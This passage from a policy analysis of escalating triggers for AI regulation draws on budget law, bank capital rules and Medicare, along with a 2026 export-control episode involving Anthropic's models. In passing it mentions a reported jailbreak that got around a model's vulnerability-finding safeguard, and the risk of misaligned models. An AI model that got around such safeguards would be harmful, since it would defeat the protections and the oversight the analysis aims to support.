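2. The Comptroller General, who heads what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed their work and reported final figures to the president.
3. The president had to order those cuts without changing them.
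4. Congress had a short time to find other savings before the cuts became final.

The law was meant to make the cuts automatic, but somebody still had to forecast economic growth, interest rates and spending, and those forecasts determined whether any cuts happened and how large they were. The drafters gave the final decision to the Comptroller General because the White House and Congress didn't trust each other's budget offices.

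In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in the law. It held that he was exercising executive power, since he had to interpret the statute, judge facts and tell the president what to cut. Congress could remove him by joint resolution, and the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise that power. Justice White argued in dissent that the removal power was no real threat to the Comptroller General's independence, and Congress had never used it. The lower court had rejected the separate argument that Congress had delegated too much power, and the Supreme Court did not rule on it.

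Congress can therefore ask GAO to study AI auditors, as the federal FRONTIER Act would, but it could not let a GAO finding trigger a licensing duty. An executive branch official could make the finding, but would be more subject to the president's control. Since 2020 the Court has struck down limits on the president's power to fire the heads of two agencies, so Congress may not be able to do much to protect that official from being fired.

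The drafters had expected a lawsuit, so they included a fast-track vote as a fallback. A joint committee would put the cuts into a resolution, and both houses would vote on it under a deadline. In July 1986 Congress used this procedure to confirm $11.7 billion of cuts that had been in force since March. It did not impose new cuts for 1987, and instead came close to the target on paper, partly through one-off savings such as selling the railroad Conrail. This suggests that legislators find it easier to keep cuts people have already absorbed than to vote for new ones.

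In September 1987 Congress repaired the trigger by giving the decision to OMB, and loosened the targets in the same law.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

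OMB works for the president, who usually wanted to avoid both defense cuts and an argument about taxes, so it had reason to forecast a low deficit. In October 1989 it projected a 1990 deficit of about $116 billion. The actual deficit was nearly twice that, though a weaker economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks explain much of the gap. The law also applied its test to the forecast at a set time and required no later check of the actual deficit, so Congress could pass the test by moving a military payday into a different fiscal year, which saved no money.

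If a capability trigger relied on one scheduled test a year, a developer could avoid setting it off by finishing its most capable model the week after the test. The official who activates the duty should not also control the measurement, and someone should compare the measurement with what happened later.

In 1990 Congress replaced fixed deficit targets with spending caps and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits had to be paid for. Automatic cuts would now follow mainly from Congress's own decisions, whereas under the old targets a recession could also trigger them by widening the deficit. An AI trigger tied to the best score in the industry would have the same flaw as the old targets, because it would burden a company for a rival's progress.

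### Letting a legislature decide

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can change anyone's legal duties only by passing a measure in both houses and then either getting the president's signature or overriding a veto. A fast-track procedure can shorten the debate but can't remove these steps. A president who opposed AI regulation could therefore veto Congress's finding that a trigger had been met, and supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

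The vote is more useful if the duty starts unless Congress stops it. When Congress wanted to close military bases, it had an independent commission draw up lists that would take effect unless both houses passed a resolution against them. Members could object to losing a base but could not save it by delaying a vote, and Congress did not block any of the five lists between 1988 and 2005. An AI agency could propose a heavier duty on the same terms. But the process takes weeks, so it would suit a new licensing rule better than an order to stop a model that is helping someone attack a power grid.

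### Vague triggers after *Loper Bright*

Even when an agency finds that a trigger has been met, judges decide what the trigger's words mean. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a forty-year-old rule under which courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they still give agencies considerable leeway on facts.

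Suppose a statute requires outside testing of any model that gives "substantial help" with a biological weapon, and an agency finds that novices using the model complete 30% more of the necessary steps. A court would probably accept the 30% figure if the experiment was sound. But the court could disagree with the agency about whether 30% counts as "substantial help", because that depends on what the statute means, and its ruling could come after two years of litigation, when the model was already obsolete.

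A legislature could write the percentage into the law, but it might soon go out of date. It would probably be better for the law to expressly require the agency to define "substantial help" by regulation. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate that kind of choice, and a court would then review only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. Bullock warns that courts have lately been skeptical when agencies interpret broad rulemaking powers generously, and he would prefer that the statute clearly grant the power to enforce. That is good advice for triggers too, because an agency will hesitate to use authority it has to infer.

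### June 2026: restrictions without a trigger

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that came close to creating a trigger where the law contained none. It called for a classified process to measure how well AI models can hack, and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to determine when a model was capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".

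That finding created no binding duties, although the order set a capability threshold and named a decision-maker. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a private letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign person could use the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

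Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government also believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, and said none was required.

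Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), objecting that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimizing the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported it in an open letter. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days before.

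The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce often sends private letters requiring licenses for particular sales, such as chip equipment for certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds nothing new in the method but calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had told companies in three published opinions that remote use of software was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power.

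A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would normally decide what "export" means without deferring to Commerce. But the 2018 export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the general law on judicial review, which *Loper Bright* interpreted. Anyone challenging such a letter therefore has more limited access to judicial review than most regulated companies do.

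Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 for the standards, evidence and technical evaluations behind the decision. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, includes their questions about whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, what it would take to lift the controls, and who would decide. A decent statute would have settled these questions in advance.

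The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26, a second letter let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 after Lutnick found suitable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his June 30 withdrawal of the June 12 controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

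Critics, including Bullock, called the result "de facto licensing". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued this most fully. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed in July. The government then finalized its voluntary framework in August without publishing it. Kessler's testimony supports the critics, since he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

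The label fairly describes what happened to two leading developers, though an actual licensing law would at least publish its standard and give companies a deadline and an appeal. The administration can reasonably answer that it acted three days after Fable 5's release, faster than any ordinary rulemaking could. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Without a published standard or the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a real danger, overreacted to a minor flaw, or punished a company they were already fighting in court.

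### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan

Two proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, would replace this kind of improvisation with a written emergency power. Neither is law. Obernolte, who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that a House member was still pressing in late August for a committee to take up the bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that no AI bill approved by a committee that summer had reached the House floor. A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

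| | FRONTIER Act | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | The Secretary of Commerce | Senior officials in offices that the statute names |
| What the order needs at first | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Criteria that the statute would set |
| When it lapses | After 45 days at most | After 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| What it needs to continue | A written finding, good for 90 days and renewable | A court ruling based on "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm |
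| Who has to go to court | The developer, after a final order | The government |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verifier can start the process. If it determines that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The 72 hours begin only when the verifier makes that determination, so a hesitant verifier can delay the referral by continuing to study the problem. The Secretary then only has to consider issuing an order and has no deadline to reply. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets state attorneys general sign up to receive referrals, so a Secretary who ignored one could not be sure it would stay private. Congress could add a duty to answer each referral in writing within three days.

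The Secretary can also act without a referral. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and can stop the development, release or internal use of a model. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

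If the Secretary issues an order on day 0, the developer has until day 10 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order expires seven days after that decision or on day 45, whichever comes first. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 0 might therefore wait until day 30 for a decision and until day 37 to learn whether a final order would follow.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for information sufficient to support a reasonable belief, which is enough to suspend a contractor during an investigation. ARI's "substantial evidence" standard usually means, in federal case law, evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and it can fall short of more likely than not. The larger difference is in who applies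 the standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary picks would judge the Secretary's own order, while ARI would leave that to a court.

The bill allows a court to review an order only once it is final, except for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington, D.C., could then set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. But if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could examine whether the evidence had justified it. June's controls lasted 18 days, so similar controls under this bill could end before a judge could review them. The Secretary could not reissue the same order, because a second provisional order would need materially different facts. Still, six weeks off the market is a long time, and Congress could let a judge review a provisional order after about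 ten days while the order stayed in force.

ARI requires the government to go to court, which discourages officials from issuing an order they cannot defend. It also gives them only three days to turn what may be classified and incomplete evidence into a legal case. The order stays in force while the court considers it, but lapses if the court has not ruled within a fixed period. ARI does not say how long that period should be. If it is too short, a necessary order could lapse before a slow judge rules, so the statute should also set a deadline for the ruling.

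Some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions seem designed to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Every order would have to state its basis, and Congress would get a copy within three days. If the Secretary had published methods for judging this kind of risk, a final order would need a technical assessment that applied them. A Secretary who published no methods would escape that requirement, so Congress should make publication compulsory.

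The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the letter to Anthropic, which Lutnick based on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. That danger is not by itself a catastrophic risk under the bill. A future Secretary could give the same reason, call it an export matter and avoid the hearing, the time limits and the written finding. To prevent this, Congress would have to extend the clause to any order that in practice takes a frontier model away from the American public, whatever the stated reason.

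## Bank capital rules as a working example

American banks have been subject to an escalating law since 1991, while no escalating AI law has been in force long enough to judge the design by its results. Under the bank rules, called prompt corrective action, a bank that runs low on capital faces limits on growth, then forced changes, then closure. The statute sets the main deadlines.

Congress created the system because supervisors in the 1980s had let failing savings banks stay open while their losses grew. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet capital minimums. In about half of them, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the shortage. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally, so Congress took some of that discretion away.

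### Five categories and a deadline

Capital is what a bank's owners would have left if the bank sold all its assets at the value on its books and repaid all its debts. A bank with $100 million in assets and $94 million in debts has $6 million of capital, so it can lose that much before its depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose money.

Regulators measure a bank's capital in several ways. The leverage ratio compares it with all of the bank's assets. The risk-based ratios give safe assets, such as government bonds, less weight than risky loans. The current figures come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, the online text of the Federal Reserve's rule.

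| Category | Total capital (risk-based) | Tier 1 capital (risk-based) | Common equity (risk-based) | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
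| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet every figure in the first or second row to qualify for that row's category.

A hypothetical bank has $1 billion in assets and $65 million of capital, all of it common stock. Its risk-weighted assets are always 60% of its total assets. Its borrowers then begin to default.

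| | Capital ($ million) | Assets ($ million) | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65 | 1,000 | 10.8% | 6.5% | Well capitalized |
| After losing $15 million | 50 | 985 | 8.5% | 5.1% | Adequately capitalized |
| After losing $12 million more | 38 | 973 | 6.5% | 3.9% | Undercapitalized |
| After losing $10 million more | 28 | 963 | 4.8% | 2.9% | Significantly undercapitalized |
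| After losing $10 million more | 18 | 953 | 3.1% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized |

The first $15 million changes little, although regulators can now restrict the deposits the bank buys through brokers. Once the bank is undercapitalized, the U.S. Code generally gives it 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and the regulator 60 days to act on the plan. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it generally cannot open a branch, buy another company or enter a new line of business. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets (about $49 million here). The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters.

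At the next stage the regulator must impose at least one remedy from a list that includes a forced sale of shares, a merger and the dismissal of executives. The bank also needs the regulator's approval to pay bonuses to senior executives. A bank still in the previous category faces the same treatment if it does not submit an acceptable plan or does not carry it out.

Once the bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership, which normally means closing it. The regulator can do something else only if it documents its reasons and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. A bank that is still critically undercapitalized after roughly a year must go into receivership unless it is solvent and improving and the heads of both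 agencies certify that it is viable.

Regulators kept some discretion. They can treat a bank in an unsafe condition as though it were one category lower, but they cannot use this power to move it into the lowest category.

The imaginary bank would still have $18 million of capital when the 90 days began. If its books were accurate, closing it promptly should cost the insurance fund little or nothing.

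### What happened to 569 banks

Researchers in the 1990s doubted that capital would fall early enough to be a useful warning. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King found in 1995 that most banks at significant risk of failure in 1984–1989 would not have counted as undercapitalized under the new rules. A year later, Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that capital was likely to trigger intervention only after examiners knew about a bank's problems.

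The financial crisis then provided a large test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. At that rate, the imaginary bank would have cost the fund about $264 million, even though its books showed $18 million of capital. Closing a bank is expensive, but much of the gap presumably came from losses the accounts had not yet recorded.

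Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rules, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Capital is a lagging indicator, which means it changes after the trouble it is supposed to reveal. By the end of 2007, loans in or near default made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, against 1% at healthy ones, and most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Supervisors had often noticed the trouble, since 82.5% of the 252 failed banks that GAO checked had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But regulators often took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or triggered the capital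 rules.

The comparison between failed banks leaves out some of the system's benefits. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the lower categories, and a bank that survived for that reason would not appear in the figures. The 90-day deadline gives the FDIC time to find buyers, which the agency says brings higher bids. State regulators under pressure to keep a bank open can point to the statute. These advantages are real, but the accounts of them come mostly from officials who use the system, and its main purpose was to reduce the cost of bank failures.

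### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, and its capital ratios excluded most of those losses. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that its holding company had a common equity ratio of 12%, nearly twice what a bank needs to count as well capitalized and above the average for its size. California closed the bank on March 10, 2023. It was well capitalized "even at the end", according to a primer posted by the Virginia Bankers Association.

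Signature Bank, which had a ratio of 10%, failed two days later. The FDIC put the combined cost to the insurance fund at $22.5 billion. Prompt corrective action did not help in either case because neither bank had triggered it.

Examiners again raised concerns early, questioning Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand) and risk management from 2018. In 2021 they found "foundational shortcomings" in how it tested for a cash shortage. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Fed had instructed examiners to weigh the number of unresolved concerns but had not specified how many were too many. Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many as the average bank in its supervisory program. The FDIC took enforcement action against Signature one day before that bank failed.

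### Triggers that would act sooner

GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on measures other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. The regulators set up a working group and raised some of the capital ratios in 2013, but GAO records that they never added the other triggers. Separately, Congress told the Federal Reserve in 2010 to write an early-remediation rule for large bank holding companies that used forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it.

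After the 2023 bank failures, GAO asked Congress to require non-capital triggers. In November 2024, GAO also urged the Federal Reserve to complete the missing rule, according to Reg Report's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024). According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its escalation procedures in August 2026.

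FDIC officials gave a good reason to hesitate when they warned that the factors behind past crises may not matter in the next one. Silicon Valley Bank's losses support their warning. GAO's 2011 model treated large securities holdings as a sign of safety because a bank can normally sell securities quickly for cash, but Silicon Valley Bank had large holdings and lost money on them.

Earlier signals are also less certain. In GAO's model, a typical bank in early 2008 had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year. A large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased that to 7.8%, so more than nine in ten banks with that warning sign would survive the year. A trigger at that level could justify an extra examination or a pause in dividends, but not closing the bank.

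The FDIC made a simpler change in August 2023. If a bank has not fixed a serious concern by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement action and justify in writing any decision not to take it. The FDIC told GAO it planned to go further and expect escalation in such cases. Under the 2023 rule, examiners would have had to consider action against Signature as early as 2019. The rule does not depend on predicting which risk will cause the next crisis, because it applies to problems that examiners have already found and the bank has not fixed.

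### Capital buffers for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes adapting bank rules to the models that AI companies use internally. "Macro-prudential" rules are meant to protect a whole industry from risks that build up in many companies at once. After the 2008 crisis, for example, an international agreement called Basel III let regulators make banks hold extra capital when lending was growing unusually fast, and relax the requirement later.

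Mehta's equivalent of capital is a set of safeguards: more testing, more independent audits, and limits on what a model can reach. The amount required depends on three scores. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A (autonomy) and R (reach) run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous or most widely connected system, respectively. The second score counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, giving more weight to hours from independent testers and from those with deeper access. The third, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

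The paper describes a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its estimated autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, for an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10^25. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the regulator takes the high end of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. That roughly doubles the ECAR to 6.4 × 10^25, above the top tier's illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25. The company has logged 1,680 hours of testing, but its own staff did most of it, so only 588 hours count toward the required 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for consistency, below the minimum of 0.75. Until an independent audit is complete, it therefore loses write access to the company's software pipeline and may not gain users or tools.

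Applying stricter rules when there is more uncertainty is a good idea, because developers that withhold information then face those rules. The testing score also has an advantage over a plain capability threshold. A bank can stay out of the lower categories by raising capital, which is what regulators want. Similarly, a developer can improve its testing score by paying for more independent tests, but it can avoid a capability threshold only by building a weaker model or hiding what the model can do.

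### The Capability Surge Index

To tighten safeguards across the industry when progress speeds up, Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index. Its main input is how fast the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories has been rising. If E is that total and w is the period over which the regulator measures it, the growth rate is

(E now − E at the start of w) / E at the start of w

A rise from 4 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 in one quarter would be growth of 50%. The index would also use the slope of scores on standard tests of AI agents and the number of models that cross thresholds for dangerous abilities. Mehta does not give a formula for combining these three measures.

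A high reading would require the regulator to respond publicly with reasons, but the regulator could leave the safeguards unchanged. Basel III gives bank regulators the same "guided discretion". This discretion is a weakness, given how supervisors used theirs before 2008 and again before 2023. Mehta partly compensates for it with a faster trigger, under which a model that crosses a threshold announced in advance can face tighter controls at once.

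The index's main input can also miss industry-wide growth, because A and R compare each model with the leader. If every laboratory's models became twice as autonomous in a year, no A would change. With compute and reach constant, the main input would show no growth during the kind of surge it is supposed to detect. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for an industry-wide rule. It works for ranking models against one another, but measuring growth requires a fixed scale.

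The index also measures speed, and a slowdown does not make existing models safer. Mehta would relax the extra safeguards in calmer periods, partly because rules that visibly loosen may survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten. Relaxing the surcharge is reasonable as long as the basic safeguards still depend on what each model can do.

| Input | What exists now | What is missing |
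|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers' own counts, which they sometimes disclose | A standard adjustment for better algorithms |
| Autonomy and reach | Nothing standardized | A scale that different evaluators would apply the same way |
| Weighted testing hours | Testing by companies and some outsiders | Common records, and weights based on evidence |
| Consistency score | Many separate safety tests | An agreed set of tests |
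| Scores on agent tasks | Public benchmarks | Agreement on which ones count |
| Dangerous-ability thresholds | Companies' own thresholds and tests | Thresholds that mean the same at every company |
| Links between laboratories | Scattered knowledge of shared suppliers, data and tools | Regular reports to someone who can compare them |

A regulator could start using benchmark slopes and disclosed compute fairly soon, but most of ECAR would be guesswork. Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrative and the weights for testers' access as placeholders, and wants a voluntary pilot to calibrate them. Mehta also acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are.

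### Accounts, units and the power to close

Banks file financial reports every quarter, and the U.S. Code's *Accounting objectives, standards, and requirements* calls for accounting rules that accurately reflect their capital and "facilitate prompt corrective action". AI has only the beginnings of such a reporting system, in developers' risk reports, METR's visits to Anthropic and Illinois's coming compliance audits. None of these produces a figure that outsiders could use to compare companies, as they can use leverage ratios to compare banks.

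That comparison is possible because banks count in dollars. An auditor can also check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital, and no such equation holds for a model's abilities. Even so, banks made their assets look safer by choosing favorable assumptions in their internal models. Regulators responded by adding a floor to the Basel rules: the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own method cannot count as less than 72.5% of the standard method's result. Mehta would similarly have developers publish both their own ECAR and a standardized one. This would show where the two differ, but someone would first have to write the standard method.

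Closure powers differ even more. The FDIC can take over a failed bank, repay insured depositors and sell the loans to a healthier bank. In AI, the nearest equivalents are the Commerce Department's legally doubtful June letter to Anthropic and the emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act. Selling a seized dangerous model to another company would not make it safe, and nobody can recall leaked weights. Neither of the agencies that Mehta would put in charge can currently force a developer to report an incident.

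Timing is also a problem, because an undercapitalized bank and its regulator can spend 105 days agreeing on a plan. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by about a quarter, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Bank supervisors also missed the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, despite having decades of bank failures from which to learn which ratios matter.

Two features of bank law would work for AI even without a common measure of danger. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general normally has six months to report on why it happened and how the regulator handled it. An AI law could require the same after any catastrophic or near-catastrophic incident. The FDIC's rule on unresolved concerns would be useful before an incident occurs. Under an AI version, if an evaluator found a serious weakness and the developer had not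 fixed it by the next review, the regulator would have to impose a stronger measure or explain in writing why not. Reviews would have to be much more frequent than a bank's, perhaps every month or two, and evaluators would need protection from pressure to call serious weaknesses minor.

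## How triggered duties are repealed, delayed or overridden

An escalating law sets out what a government will do later, but the legislators who pass it cannot force their successors to follow through. Congress can repeal almost any statute an earlier Congress passed, and state legislatures can do the same with their own laws. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, now called time inconsistency. A policy that is best to announce in advance may look worse to policymakers when it is time to carry it out, and people who foresee this will not believe the announcement.

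Triggers make the problem worse because they take effect just as their costs become visible. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will face a duty costing $200 million. While the bill is in committee, the duty's expected cost to the developer is $20 million. Once one of its models meets the trigger, the cost is $200 million, and the developer can justify spending ten times as much on lobbying and legal fees to escape the duty. The people the duty protects gain no similar reason to defend it, because nobody can identify who would have been harmed by a disaster that did not happen.

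California's legislature cannot amend a law that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the voters approve the change or the initiative allows it. The state's 2020 privacy initiative, for example, lets legislators amend it only in ways that further its purpose. An AI trigger passed by initiative would be hard for legislators to weaken, but also hard for them to correct, and Congress could still override it.

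### Six ways out

| Route | Who can take it | What happens to the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature, usually with the governor or president | It disappears |
| Postponement | The same people, who often find it easier to agree on | It stays in the statute but does not begin |
| Redefining the trigger | The legislature, or an agency that sets the threshold | It applies later, or to fewer companies |
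| Starving the agency | Whoever controls its budget or appointments | It applies, but nobody can administer it |
| Non-enforcement | The agency or attorney general | It applies only on paper |
| Preemption | Congress | The state law remains but nobody can enforce it |

Congress amended Gramm-Rudman-Hollings in 1987 to loosen its deficit targets. Cutting an agency's funding or declining to enforce a law attracts less attention than amending it, because neither requires a vote on the duty itself. Both are also hard to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law. The state frontier laws rely on attorneys general to seek penalties, and New York's expressly bars private citizens from suing, so one elected official can leave a state's duties unenforced.

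New York's amended RAISE Act, in the State Senate text, makes large developers pay the operating costs of the office that oversees them, which gives the office some protection against losing its funding. A legislature could still restrict what the office spends, but it could not cite a shortage of tax revenue as the reason.

### Medicare's formula for paying doctors

Congress overrode its own trigger for the longest time in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 set a target for spending on doctors' services, called the sustainable growth rate. The target rose with doctors' costs, the number of patients, economic growth per person and changes in the law. If spending exceeded the target, Medicare would pay doctors less for every service the following year.

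The formula started from an index of doctors' costs and applied an adjustment. In simplified form, with T as the target and A as actual spending, the adjustment was

0.75 × (T − A)/A + 0.33 × (total T − total A)/A

where the totals ran from 1996. If spending was 2% above target this year and the accumulated excess was 10% of a year's spending, the adjustment was about −4.8%. The law limited it to −7% in any one year.

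The first cut, of about 5%, came in 2002, and Congress let it happen. Another of more than 4% was due in 2003, and Congress replaced it with a small increase. Between 2003 and 2014 it passed 17 laws to override the cuts. These patches delayed the cuts without canceling them. The early ones let spending above the target pile up, and from late 2006 Congress generally told Medicare to calculate the next year's fees as though the patch had never existed. Suppose a formula orders a further 5% cut every year and Congress blocks each one in this way. After five years the cut waiting to take effect is

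1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The scheduled cut reached about 10% in 2008, 21% in 2010 and 27% in 2012. Congress missed a deadline in 2010, so rates were officially 21% lower for more than three weeks in June, until it passed another temporary fix that restored them retroactively.

Almost nobody defended the formula by then, but repeal looked expensive because official budget forecasts had to include the scheduled cuts, so cancelling them counted as new spending. In early 2013 the Congressional Budget Office lowered its ten-year estimate of the cost of freezing doctors' fees from about $245 billion to $138 billion, mainly because health spending had slowed, and repeal became easier to contemplate. The last scheduled cut, 21.2%, was due on April 1, 2015. Medicare held back claims for two weeks while Congress finished a bill to replace the formula. The bill passed the House 392–37 and the Senate 92–8.

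The trigger was badly designed as well as politically weak. It based every doctor's cut on the total that all doctors billed, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests faced the same cut as one who ordered more. But the formula did have some effect. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, calculated that Congress had paid for nearly all of the patches with savings elsewhere, mostly in health programs. Even a duty that legislators always override can force them to offer something in exchange if they must vote repeatedly to override it.

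### The payment board that never had a member

In 2010 the Affordable Care Act set up a different kind of trigger for Medicare. Each year the program's chief actuary would compare projected growth in spending per patient with a target. If growth was too high, an Independent Payment Advisory Board of 15 experts had to propose savings, and the health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed a plan that saved as much. The statute forbade the board to ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits, so it could propose little except lower payments to doctors, drug companies and insurers. Most hospitals were exempt until 2020.

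The drafters had learned from earlier failures. An actuary, not a politician, decided whether the trigger had been met. If the board did not produce a plan, the secretary had to write one. The drafters also tried to protect the board from repeal. The act let Congress use a special procedure to abolish it only in 2017, and only with the support of three-fifths of all members of each house.

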